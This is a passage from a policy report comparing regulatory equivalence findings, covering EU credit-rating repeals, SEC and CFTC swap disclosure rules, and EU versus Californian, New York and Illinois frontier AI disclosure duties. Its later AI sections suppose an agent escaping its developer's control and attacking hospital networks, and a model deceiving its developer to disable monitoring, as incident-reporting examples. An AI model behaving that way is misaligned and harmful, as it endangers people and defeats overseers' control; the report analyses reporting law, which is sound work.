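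Some changes would also be easy to overlook. The provisions put forward for Australia's compliance rules included a standard on compliance programmes from a non-government body. Australia's markets regulator referred to the standard in guidance and asked licence applicants whether their arrangements were consistent with it. The non-government body could revise the standard without any change to Australian legislation.

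The CFTC said that the public in any country could present facts bearing on its findings. This takes no effort from the CFTC, but it works only if someone with no stake in the relief is following Australian banking rules.

### How Canada lost its credit-rating finding

In 2019 the European Commission repealed five credit-rating findings, a well-documented case of drift in the home rules. Banks and insurers in the EU can use credit ratings for certain regulatory purposes only if the rating agency has EU approval. One of several routes to approval depends on an equivalence decision for the country where the agency is based. The dates for Canada come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019).

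| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2012 | The Commission finds Canada's rules equivalent |
| 21 May 2013 | The EU adopts stricter rules for its own agencies, which will count in equivalence assessments from 1 June 2018 |
| 6 July 2017 | Canada's securities regulators propose amendments, saying they are needed to keep EU recognition |
| 13 July 2017 | The Commission asks ESMA to assess Canada against the new rules |
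| 17 November 2017 | ESMA advises that Canada would meet their objectives if the amendments became law before June 2018 |
| 29 March 2018 | Canada's regulators announce a delay until later in the year; they subsequently tell the Commission that the plans are on hold |
| 1 June 2018 | The stricter test takes effect |
| 29 July 2019 | The Commission repeals its finding |

The finding on Canada failed because the EU had raised its own standard, not because Canadian law had become weaker. The Commission accepted that Canadian law still met all three of the original conditions. The EU gave other countries five years to meet the stricter test, and the finding stayed in force for more than 14 months after that test took effect.

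The Commission's reasons read much like a rule-by-rule assessment. It listed EU duties and noted that Canada had "no explicit requirement" or nothing as detailed. For example, EU law forbids an agency from rating a company if someone who owns more than 10 per cent of the agency also owns more than 10 per cent of that company. Canada instead had a general duty to design reasonable internal safeguards, subject to monitoring and evaluation. The CFTC had accepted a general duty of this kind in place of its rule on monitoring position limits. The Commission did not accept Canada's duty, and it offered no evidence that Canadian agencies had issued biased ratings.

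The Commission could reply that a general duty is a poor substitute for a ban, because supervisors cannot easily see a large shareholder's influence. That is a fair argument about conflicts of interest, but it is less persuasive for some of the other gaps, such as agencies not having to highlight in each rating that it is only their opinion.

Argentina, Australia, Brazil and Singapore lost their findings at the same time, while Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States received new ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission implementing decisions on CRA Regulation equivalence* (2019). The losses did little damage. A&O Shearman's *EU Credit Rating Equivalence Decisions Repealed* mentions only agencies from Japan, Mexico and the United States as having relied on equivalence, and all three countries kept it. Agencies elsewhere could rely on endorsement, in which a related EU agency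 vouches for foreign ratings. Singapore's agencies already did, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore will continue to be* (2019). Canada's regulators therefore had little to lose by shelving their amendments.

It was the first time the EU had withdrawn market access rights of this kind, although it had let some temporary Swiss permissions lapse, according to Bloomberg's *EU to Strip Five Countries of Some Market Access Rights, FT Says*. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the Commission, said the repeals set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence" (quoted from the *Financial Times* in MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019)). Some in the industry saw them as a warning about British access after Brexit (FIA's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns*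 (2019)). But it is much easier to withdraw a finding that hardly anyone uses than one on which EU banks depend, so the precedent is a poor guide to how the EU would treat a market like London's.

### Monitoring and expiry dates in the EU

Since 2020, EU law has required ESMA and its sister authorities for banking and insurance to monitor countries that have equivalence decisions. They must track changes in rules, enforcement and markets, which covers three of the four kinds of drift. They report confidentially each year to the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, so outsiders can't tell which gaps the authorities have found or whether the Commission has acted on them.

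Data protection has a more public procedure. The GDPR requires a review of each adequacy decision at least every four years, and the Commission must monitor developments between reviews. In January 2024 it published a review of eleven findings that predated the GDPR, some of them more than 20 years old, and kept them all. EU privacy law had become stricter since those findings, as the credit-rating rules had, but several of the countries had also modernised their own laws. The "essentially equivalent" test also allows more variation in rules than the Commission allowed Canada on credit ratings.

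The European Commission's 2021 adequacy decisions for the UK were the first with an expiry date, which was June 2025. The UK was then changing its data protection law, so the Commission extended the decisions by six months to assess the finished Act. In December 2025 it renewed them until December 2031.

Unlike the CFTC's promise, an expiry date ends a finding if nobody acts. When the CFTC let its four-year deadline pass, its findings continued. If the European Commission had done nothing about the UK, companies would have lost the simplest legal basis for sending data there. That gave the Commission, the British government and thousands of companies a reason to get the review done. The disadvantage is that firms have to plan for a lapse that probably won't happen. An expiry date also works only if the regulator is willing to let the finding lapse, and the Commission has repeatedly extended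 its findings on UK clearinghouses because EU firms still depend on them.

### Citing provisions or citing outcomes

How a regulator words a finding affects how soon anyone notices that the foreign rules have changed. In the invented board-report example, the foreign rule required an annual report plus an immediate alert when risk changed materially. Suppose Article 12 of the foreign law requires that alert when a dealer's losses reach 5 per cent of its capital, and the home regulator accepts this.

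If the finding cites Article 12 and the 5 per cent figure, it goes out of date when the figure changes, but also when renumbering moves the same words to Article 30. Dealers would then need an amended finding even though nothing had changed for any board.

A finding worded only as "the board must learn of a serious loss in time to act" would remain valid after the move to Article 30. It would probably also remain valid if the threshold rose to 7 per cent, then 10, then 14, because each figure looks tolerably close to the one before. After those three increases, a loss would have to be nearly three times as large before the board heard of it, yet no one would have had a clear reason at any stage to reopen the finding.

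Exact citations can also miss a weakening of the rules. If another article redefines "capital" more generously, the wording of Article 12 and its 5 per cent figure stay the same, so the alert comes later.

The SEC's orders take a middle course by citing particular foreign laws as amended. A French dealer never has to follow a repealed version, and the SEC doesn't have to reissue its order every time the EU changes a law. But an amendment that weakens a law also takes effect under the order automatically, and remains acceptable until the SEC intervenes. The SEC therefore needs to hear about changes, and its cooperation agreements with foreign supervisors provide for regular consultation and information exchange.

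It seems best to record the purpose, the provisions and the few figures that decided the original finding, and to compare each later version of the rules with that record, not with the previous version. In the example, 14 per cent would be compared with the original 5 per cent, not with 10.

### What to do about drift

The mildest response is to amend the finding, which is enough when the rules have changed without becoming weaker. Sometimes no amendment is needed. In 2020 the CFTC announced that findings covering one of its recordkeeping rules would also cover a second rule to the extent that it duplicated the first. The CFTC had also just made its antitrust rule for dealers eligible for substituted compliance, but when trade groups asked it to add that rule to the 2013 findings, it said only that it would consider applications.

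If a change in the foreign rules has left one specific gap, the assessor can keep the finding and add a condition that fills the gap. For example, the Commission might have kept its finding on Canada for rating agencies that adopted the missing safeguards themselves, much as it let US clearinghouses qualify through their internal rules. That would have worked only if Canadian regulators could enforce the safeguards, because EU law requires binding duties.

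Suspension suits an urgent problem, particularly one limited to a few firms. An order by the CFTC (2020) exempts certain firms of the exchange BSE from some US rules. Each firm must report material changes to what it said in its application, and the CFTC can immediately suspend one firm's exemption without affecting the others. Regulators usually handle a single firm's breach through enforcement, though, and the SEC's French order stays in force for the other firms.

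When the foreign regime as a whole no longer meets the test, the remedy is to withdraw the finding. The SEC's rule requires notice and an opportunity for comment first, but a court can end a finding immediately, as the CJEU did with the Privacy Shield. The Canadian repeal took effect 20 days after publication, which was tolerable because agencies had another route into the EU. Banks would need far longer to move their swaps out of a foreign clearinghouse, and a regulator that can give them only a few weeks will be reluctant to withdraw the finding.

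## Defining the outcome of a disclosure duty

A capital rule exists to keep a firm solvent, so an assessor can at least ask whether a foreign capital rule does that. A disclosure rule works through a reader. The firm reports a fact, and the benefit comes only if whoever receives the report can do something useful with it. The outcome of a disclosure duty is therefore that a particular person knows a particular thing in time to act. Six questions make this specific enough to test:

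- Who receives the information?
- What can they learn from it?
- How soon do they get it?
- How reliable is it?
- Can they compare it across firms?
- What can they do with it?

A foreign duty can do well on most of these and still be useless to the home regulator, for example if a prompt, detailed and accurate report goes only to someone else. US regulators dealt with this problem in their decisions on valuation disputes, insolvency disclosures and swap data.

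### Valuation disputes

The two parties to a swap sometimes disagree about what it is worth, and the value determines how much collateral one owes the other. If a dealer thinks a client owes it $100 million and the client posts only $60 million, the dealer could lose $40 million if the client fails. This is why the SEC wants to know about large disputes.

The SEC's rule, which has the same thresholds as the CFTC's, requires dealers to promptly report disputes above $20 million that remain unresolved after three or five business days. According to an SEC staff statement (2024), they must report again if the disputed amount rises or falls by more than $20 million. Under the EU rule, dealers report at least monthly on disputes above €15 million that have lasted at least 15 business days.

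Each rule catches disputes that the other misses. If the parties settle a $50 million dispute after eight business days, the dealer has to report it under the US rule but not under the EU one. If €1 is worth $1.10, an $18 million dispute that lasts for months has to be reported under the EU rule but is below the US threshold. The EU rule is much slower, though. A dispute takes three weeks to reach 15 business days, and the next report may be up to a month after that, so the authority might first hear of the dispute after about seven weeks.

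The SEC accepted the EU rule for German and French dealers on condition that they send it the same reports they send their own authorities, "on the same basis". It proposed a similar arrangement for the United Kingdom, using the UK timetable, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Moves Forward on UK-, French-Substituted Compliance Determinations*.

| Question | US rule | EU rule alone | EU rule with copies to the SEC |
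|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it? | The SEC | EU authorities | Both |
| What can they learn? | That a dispute exceeds $20 million | That a dispute exceeds €15 million | The same as under the EU rule |
| How soon? | Promptly after three or five business days | Up to about seven weeks | Up to about seven weeks |
| How reliable is it? | The dealer's account, which the SEC can check | The dealer's account, which EU authorities can check | The dealer's account, which both can check |
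| Can they compare firms? | Partly, because dealers choose what to include | Only among firms that report to EU authorities | Partly, because US and EU thresholds differ |
| What can the SEC do? | Question the dealer early | Nothing, unless an EU authority passes the report on | Question the dealer, but later |

The condition gives the SEC the reports but doesn't make them arrive sooner. Whether seven weeks is soon enough depends on the kind of trouble the SEC wants to catch, and deadlines for reporting AI incidents require the same judgement. AIG's troubles built up slowly. Goldman Sachs asked it for $1.8 billion of collateral in July 2007, and the two firms argued over valuations well into the following year, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission that Congress set up. Either rule would have alerted regulators long before September 2008. But in a sudden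 crisis a client can fail within 15 business days, and the SEC might then learn of the dispute and the default together. The SEC acknowledged that the EU rule was slower and concluded that the two sets of rules, "taken as a whole", still promoted comparable outcomes, but that conclusion doesn't make clear which kind of trouble it had in mind.

Swiss law has no specific duty to report these disputes, so dealers had no report to copy to the SEC. In its proposed order, the SEC noted that UBS and Credit Suisse had suggested following the US reporting rule only for disputes with US counterparties. The SEC was willing to accept late reports but not missing ones. It instead made no finding on dispute reporting, which left Swiss dealers under the US rule.

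Under a US rule on bank capital, a firm could comply with the wording of its duty and tell the SEC nothing. A dealer that notifies its US banking regulator of a change in its capital category must send the SEC a copy of the notice the same day. French bank dealers don't file such notices with US banking regulators, so they would have nothing to copy. The SEC therefore required them to send it the notices of capital changes that they must give under French and EU law.

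The annual and quarterly reports that the CFTC still required in 2013 met the same need. Even if a foreign supervisor acts well on a report, the home regulator doesn't know what the report contains. A cooperation agreement helps only if the foreign supervisor passes the information on or the home regulator knows to ask for it.

### Insolvency disclosures

Some disclosures, such as the US insolvency disclosures, are for the firm's counterparty. In these, the firm warns the counterparty that a special US procedure might limit its right to end the swap or to net what the two owe each other. The SEC's original proposal for Germany would have kept these disclosures for all counterparties.

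In its final order, the SEC required dealers to make these disclosures only when the counterparty was a US person, reasoning that the insolvency consequences would not apply to non-US counterparties "in most cases". An Italian insurer trading with a Frankfurt dealer therefore had little use for the warning, but a pension fund in Ohio might need it, and EU law would not require the dealer to give it.

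So the same gap in EU law mattered for only one of the two audiences. A rule-by-rule assessor would have recorded a missing disclosure in both cases. The SEC asked what the reader could do with the information and kept only the useful duty.

The SEC's decision on Switzerland fits this reasoning less well. The two Swiss banks asked for similar relief, citing the German and French orders, and the SEC refused. It said the applicants in those countries had identified comparable requirements, but the Swiss banks had identified none. The EU provision requires firms to have procedures on the terms of their agreements, including the governing law, and to get an independent legal review of whether netting and collateral agreements are enforceable. That gives a counterparty some of the same legal certainty, though it provides no information about US insolvency law.

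The SEC's position is legally defensible, because a firm can't comply with a foreign requirement in place of the US one if the foreign requirement doesn't exist. But the disclosure is no more useful to the Italian insurer when its dealer is in Zurich. If a disclosure has no value to a group of readers, an exemption from the US rule would be more direct than looking for a foreign equivalent.

The Swiss banks also argued that parties agree in practice on how to value their swaps. The SEC replied that a supervisor can't enforce voluntary market practice. This matters for reliability because a firm can stop following a voluntary practice just when the information becomes embarrassing.

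### Swap data

A regulator can act on a single report of a valuation dispute. A single swap record is usually much less informative on its own, because the regulator wants to combine it with thousands of others. Dealers send these records to databases called trade repositories.

Suppose an insurer has sold $12 billion of protection against one company's default. Records of $4 billion are held in a US repository, $3 billion in a London one and $5 billion in a Tokyo one. If the Japanese records conceal the insurer's name, a US regulator can trace only $7 billion to it. If both parties to each London trade file a report and the reports lack a common trade code, the $3 billion may look like $6 billion. The total would be wrong even if each repository's records were accurate by its own country's standards.

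In its July 2013 guidance, the CFTC said it would consider substituted compliance for reporting to repositories, and for publishing trades in real time, only if it had direct access to all the reported data in the foreign repository. That generally meant real-time electronic access with no legal obstacles. It would then make "a detailed comparison and technical analysis" of whether the data suited its purposes. At a minimum, the CFTC had to be able to compare the data and combine it with data from other repositories, and the foreign repository had to hold all the relevant trades.

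A few countries' privacy laws let a dealer name its counterparty only if the counterparty agreed, and others prohibited disclosure altogether. The CFTC said it might consider "reasonable alternatives" where a privacy law really conflicted with its rules, but it left swap data out of its December 2013 findings.

This is close to a rule-by-rule assessment, but it is hard to see how an outcomes-based assessor could avoid it here. The CFTC could accept a different legal duty or deadline for some purposes, but to calculate an insurer's total exposure it needs records that identify the insurer, the trade and the amount in compatible ways.

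### When the format matters

The purpose of a report can also change after a regulator starts collecting it. From 2021 the SEC let dealers send dispute notices as PDF files, by email or through EDGAR, its electronic filing system. It encouraged them to include basic information, such as the parties and the amount, but required no particular fields. These notices were enough to alert staff to a dispute.

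In December 2024 the SEC decided that it also wanted to identify trends across disputes. Its rule, published the following month (SEC, 2025), requires notices to use structured data, a format in which software can pick out each item. The notices could still be difficult to compare, because a dealer can leave the standard fields empty and describe the dispute in a general text field. The SEC also only encouraged the use of standard codes identifying the parties, which one commenter had asked it to require.

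The industry wants the SEC to reconsider the requirement before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SIFMA's *Amendments to Electronic Submission Requirements for Security-based Swap Dealer Valuation Dispute Reports* (2026) estimates that a firm with its own engineers would need six months and more than $50,000 to build the new format. SIFMA also argues that EDGAR treats each notice as a separate filing, so staff can't easily follow a dispute as it grows or shrinks. The SEC had already answered that a file number links later notices to the original one. SIFMA's better suggestion is to use the format that swap dealers have used since 2018 to report disputes to the National Futures Association, the swaps industry's self-regulatory body. That would let regulators compare notices without making dealers maintain two formats.

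The SEC also applied its new format for annual compliance reports to dealers using substituted compliance. These dealers could already send the report they wrote under home-country law, provided it was in English, covered the remaining US duties and came with a certification that it was accurate and complete. The SEC refused a commenter's request to keep accepting home-country reports in their current form, saying the benefits of searchable and comparable reports "apply equally" to these firms. Some foreign dealers must also file the SEC's own financial report form within 35 days of each month's end, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Specifies Financial Reporting Conditions for Non-U.S. SBSDs*.

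Requiring a common format makes sense if staff compare the reports. But tags can't supply content that the home country's law does not require. If two countries require firms to assess their compliance in different ways, tagging will make the reports easier to find but won't make their substance more comparable.

### Does disclosure change what firms do?

A duty to disclose may also affect the firm before anyone reads the report. SIFMA writes that the prospect of notifying a regulator encourages dealers to escalate disputes promptly and involve senior managers. This is plausible, but SIFMA offers no data. Researchers have better evidence on public disclosure in other fields.

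Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. During this time a federal law began requiring suppliers to give customers an annual report on water quality, and larger suppliers had to mail it directly. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that the duty reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Suppliers take their own samples, so some of the fall could reflect changes in how they tested.

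A study of mine safety separates the effect of publishing information from the effect of bringing it to a new audience. The Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't report to the SEC. It found that the new duty reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, probably because investors became more aware of information they could already look up.

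Other findings have not held up when re-examined. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that this reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions then fell by a similar amount in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, so the end of the outbreak probably explains the fall.

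Mandated disclosure can therefore change behaviour, but an assessor can't assume it does. It would also be unfair to demand proof that a foreign disclosure rule works when the home regulator has no such proof for its own. The water and mining studies support the narrower claim that delivering information to people who would not otherwise look for it can matter a good deal.

### Public and confidential disclosure

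Confidential reports usually help only the authority that receives them, which is why the SEC wanted copies of the dispute reports. But an American investor can read a report that a company published in Paris, so a foreign duty to publish may inform home readers without any extra filing, as long as they can find the report and understand its language.

Public disclosure also lets more people act. Traders can use published swap prices to judge whether a dealer's offer is fair, but only if the prices are recent. The CFTC's 2013 exemption for foreign dealers ran until December for some rules but ended on 30 September for real-time public reporting, because the CFTC considered further delay contrary to the public interest.

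Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared the two kinds of disclosure in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* Some hospitals in Wisconsin had their performance scores published, some received them confidentially, and others received none. Publication appeared to prompt more work on areas where a hospital had scored badly. The study doesn't show how firms respond when they have to report a problem to a regulator, because the confidential scores went to the hospitals themselves.

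A public disclosure may contain less detail than a confidential one. A dealer can tell the SEC in confidence which client disputes a valuation and by how much. If the dealer had to publish the same notice, other firms might stop trading with that client, so the dealer would have a reason to describe the dispute as vaguely as the rule allowed. An assessor who accepts a public report in place of a confidential one may therefore lose the most useful details, while accepting a confidential report in place of a public one leaves investors and researchers with no information.

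### Is publication enough?

One objection is that these questions set too high a standard for a disclosure law, whose outcome is just that the information becomes public. Legislators can't predict which journalist, researcher or competitor will use it, and people may have a right to know about a risk even if they never act on it. An assessor can also check whether a firm published a document far more easily than whether the document reduced injuries.

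Treating publication as the whole outcome turns the assessment into a rule-by-rule one. The purpose repeats the duty, as in the quarterly board report example, so a foreign regime that informed the same people in another way would fail. A firm could satisfy the test by publishing 900 pages in which no reader could find the relevant figure. The mine-safety results also count against this definition, because the records were already public before the duty that made a difference.

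A reasonable middle position is to ask whether the intended readers could find, understand and use the information in time, without requiring proof that they did. To test this directly, an assessor could take several firms that publish under both countries' rules, give one group of readers the home documents and another the foreign ones, and ask both groups the same questions about each firm's risks. If the second group answered about as accurately and quickly as the first, the assessor would have evidence that the foreign duty informs people as well as the home one.

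## Comparing EU and US frontier AI disclosure duties by both methods

The EU and the US states of California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage those models' risks. The EU relies mainly on confidential reports to a regulator, while the three states rely more on publication. The laws are hard to compare by either method because similar information often goes to different readers.

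### The EU's duties

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". These are models that have the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the criteria.

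Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

The Act leaves most of the detail to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

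A developer that signs the Code writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. It also writes a Model Report for each model, with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Office gets the framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The developer publishes summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

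### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU's stricter rules but not under California's law.

Most duties in SB 53 fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a framework on ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response, and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

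"Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

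The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California closely, but Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure. In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it has the same 72-hour deadline. Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

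| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None, but simpler compliance for small firms | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
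| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published, with some redactions allowed | As California, but "in detail" | As California |
| Model report | Full report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published, with risk summaries | As California | As California, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incidents covered | Serious harm, including a single death; serious cyber breaches; lasting damage to critical infrastructure | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | As California | As California |
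| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required; developer discloses how far it used any | As California | Yearly independent audit |
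| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York |

The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) gives the EU penalty as 3 per cent of turnover. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The states' civil penalties for disclosure failures apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue has to report incidents in California, but the law sets no fine for failing to report them.

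Congress may override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and create federal duties for frontier models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A Senate draft in September would combine pre-emption with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December, so the state duties still stood.

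### A trial assessment

This assessment is an illustration that no regulator has adopted. It compares the EU with California and assumes a developer that is large enough for both laws to apply and has signed the Code. Article 55 is so general that there would be little to compare if the developer had not signed. A real finding might have to cover only signatories, much as the Commission's US privacy finding covers only companies that join a scheme.

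Both texts give some guidance about their purpose. The California legislature wrote that it wanted to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. One objective of the Code is to let the AI Office assess whether developers comply with the Act.

| Duty | Direction | Rule by rule | By outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | EU law in place of California's | No: the public may get only a summary, or nothing | Yes, if the developer also publishes it |
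| Framework | California law in place of the EU's | No: redactions and missing subjects | In part: the AI Office can read what the developer publishes |
| Model report | EU law in place of California's | No: publication is conditional and some items are missing | Yes, if the developer always publishes an adequate summary |
| Model report | California law in place of the EU's | No: summaries instead of full results | No: the AI Office couldn't check the developer's conclusions |
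| Incident reports | EU law in place of California's | No: different recipient, and some incidents missing | Mostly, if California gets copies |
| Incident reports | California law in place of the EU's | No: later, narrower and to a different recipient | No: copies would arrive late and leave out some thefts |

The rule-by-rule assessor rejects all six. It could instead accept them with a condition for every missing element, but the developer would then be following most of both laws. The outcomes-based assessor is more generous to EU law than to California's, mainly because publishing part of a detailed confidential report is easier than getting the detail missing from a public one.

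### Frameworks

A framework written for the AI Office would cover much of what California requires. Both laws require risk thresholds, the safeguards that apply at each level, and a process for updates. The Code also requires an overview of all the developer's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk, which would include security and incident response.

The main difference is who reads the disclosure. A confidential EU filing would be enough if the purpose were for some competent authority to know how the developer manages its risks. But the California legislature also mentioned the public, so an assessor has less freedom to broaden the purpose than the CFTC had with its own rules in 2013. Requiring the developer to publish its EU framework would solve the problem, but that condition is very close to the California duty itself and saves the developer only the work of writing a second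 document.

In the other direction, the recipient is less of a problem, because officials in Brussels can read a framework on a company's website. But the developer may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years, but doesn't require the developer to show that text to a foreign regulator.

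An unredacted copy would fix that, but it would still lack some of the content the Code requires. The Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. It also requires them to consider a wider range of risks than SB 53 does, including risks to democratic processes. A framework that ignored a model's ability to manipulate voters could comply with SB 53, because the law limits catastrophic risk to three kinds of model behavior and voter manipulation isn't one of them.

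### Model reports

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the Code, the developer gives the AI Office all the relevant results, an account of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Under SB 53, the developer publishes a summary of the assessment and its results.

Publishing the full EU report would be a bad way to comply with California's SB 53, because the samples might help the kind of person the test was about. The public summary described in the Code would be a better way. It includes the main results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place, though it might omit other things SB 53 requires, such as the languages the model supports, a way to contact the developer, and how far outside evaluators took part.

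A rule-by-rule assessor would count each of these as a gap. An outcomes-based assessor could ignore the languages, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, but should insist on the information about evaluators because it helps readers judge how much to trust the results. The assessor would also have to insist on unconditional publication, because California requires a report for every new frontier model, while the Code doesn't require a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

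The California report does not meet EU disclosure duties under either the outcomes-based or the rule-by-rule method. If a developer writes that tests found no serious risk, the AI Office needs to see the tests to check whether that is right. The report would be enough only if the AI Office just needed to know the developer's conclusion, but a regulator that assesses compliance needs more than that.

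### One incident, four laws

Suppose an agent built on a developer's model escapes the developer's control and breaks into the computer networks of two hospitals, one in Lyon and one in Sacramento. A patient dies at each, and both hospitals restore their systems within a day. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns from its logs that its model was involved and probably caused the deaths. It confirms this on 8 March.

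| Law | What starts the clock | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Facts that support a reasonable belief (1 March) | 4 March, 9 a.m. | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief (1 March) | 4 March, 9 a.m. | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU, as a serious cyber breach | Awareness of the model's involvement (1 March) | 6 March | AI Office and, where applicable, French authorities |
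| EU, as a death | Awareness of the model's involvement (1 March) | 11 March | AI Office and, where applicable, French authorities |
| California | Discovery of the incident (1 or 8 March) | 16 or 23 March | Office of Emergency Services |

California has two possible dates because SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident. A cautious developer would count from 1 March, but one that wanted more time could argue that it only suspected an incident until it confirmed the cause.

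If the agent were still endangering patients on 1 March, all three states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Code has no such rule. Its shortest deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That deadline doesn't apply here because the hospitals recovered.

The EU report is also more detailed. The states ask for little beyond the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The Code also asks for the chain of events, the harm done and the developer's response. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks, which are optional in California, and a final report on the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

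Judged by outcomes, the EU rule would therefore serve California better than its own rule for this incident, provided that reports were copied to Sacramento. The first report would arrive on 6 March, 10 to 17 days before the California deadline. Without copies, the EU rule would be much less useful to California, because the legislature wanted authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and the AI Office isn't responsible for hospitals in Sacramento.

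In the other direction, a copy of the California report could reach Brussels more than two weeks after the EU deadline. The developer would also have to send it, because SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and names only American authorities as possible recipients of forwarded reports.

The laws differ more over incidents in which nobody is hurt. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer must tell the EU's AI Office within five days. None of the three states requires a report unless the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. But if a model deceives its developer during internal use to disable monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, all three states require a report. The Code's list of reportable harms has no category for this, though the developer might mention it later in an updated Model Report.

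An assessor would have to fill that gap with a condition. The extra detail in the EU's hospital report can't make up for it, because the two reports concern different events.

The EU duties are also less certain than their deadlines make them seem. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the reports that developers of general-purpose models owe under Article 55.

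### An equivalence test already in state law

SB 53 has its own procedure for accepting federal rules, but no others. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated federal standard then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section, to the extent it meets that standard.

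New York and Illinois have versions of the same clause, with some important differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Designation | Optional | Optional | Mandatory, if a standard qualifies |
| Test for incident rules | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
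| Must the federal standard require audits? | No | No | Yes, substantially equivalent or stricter |
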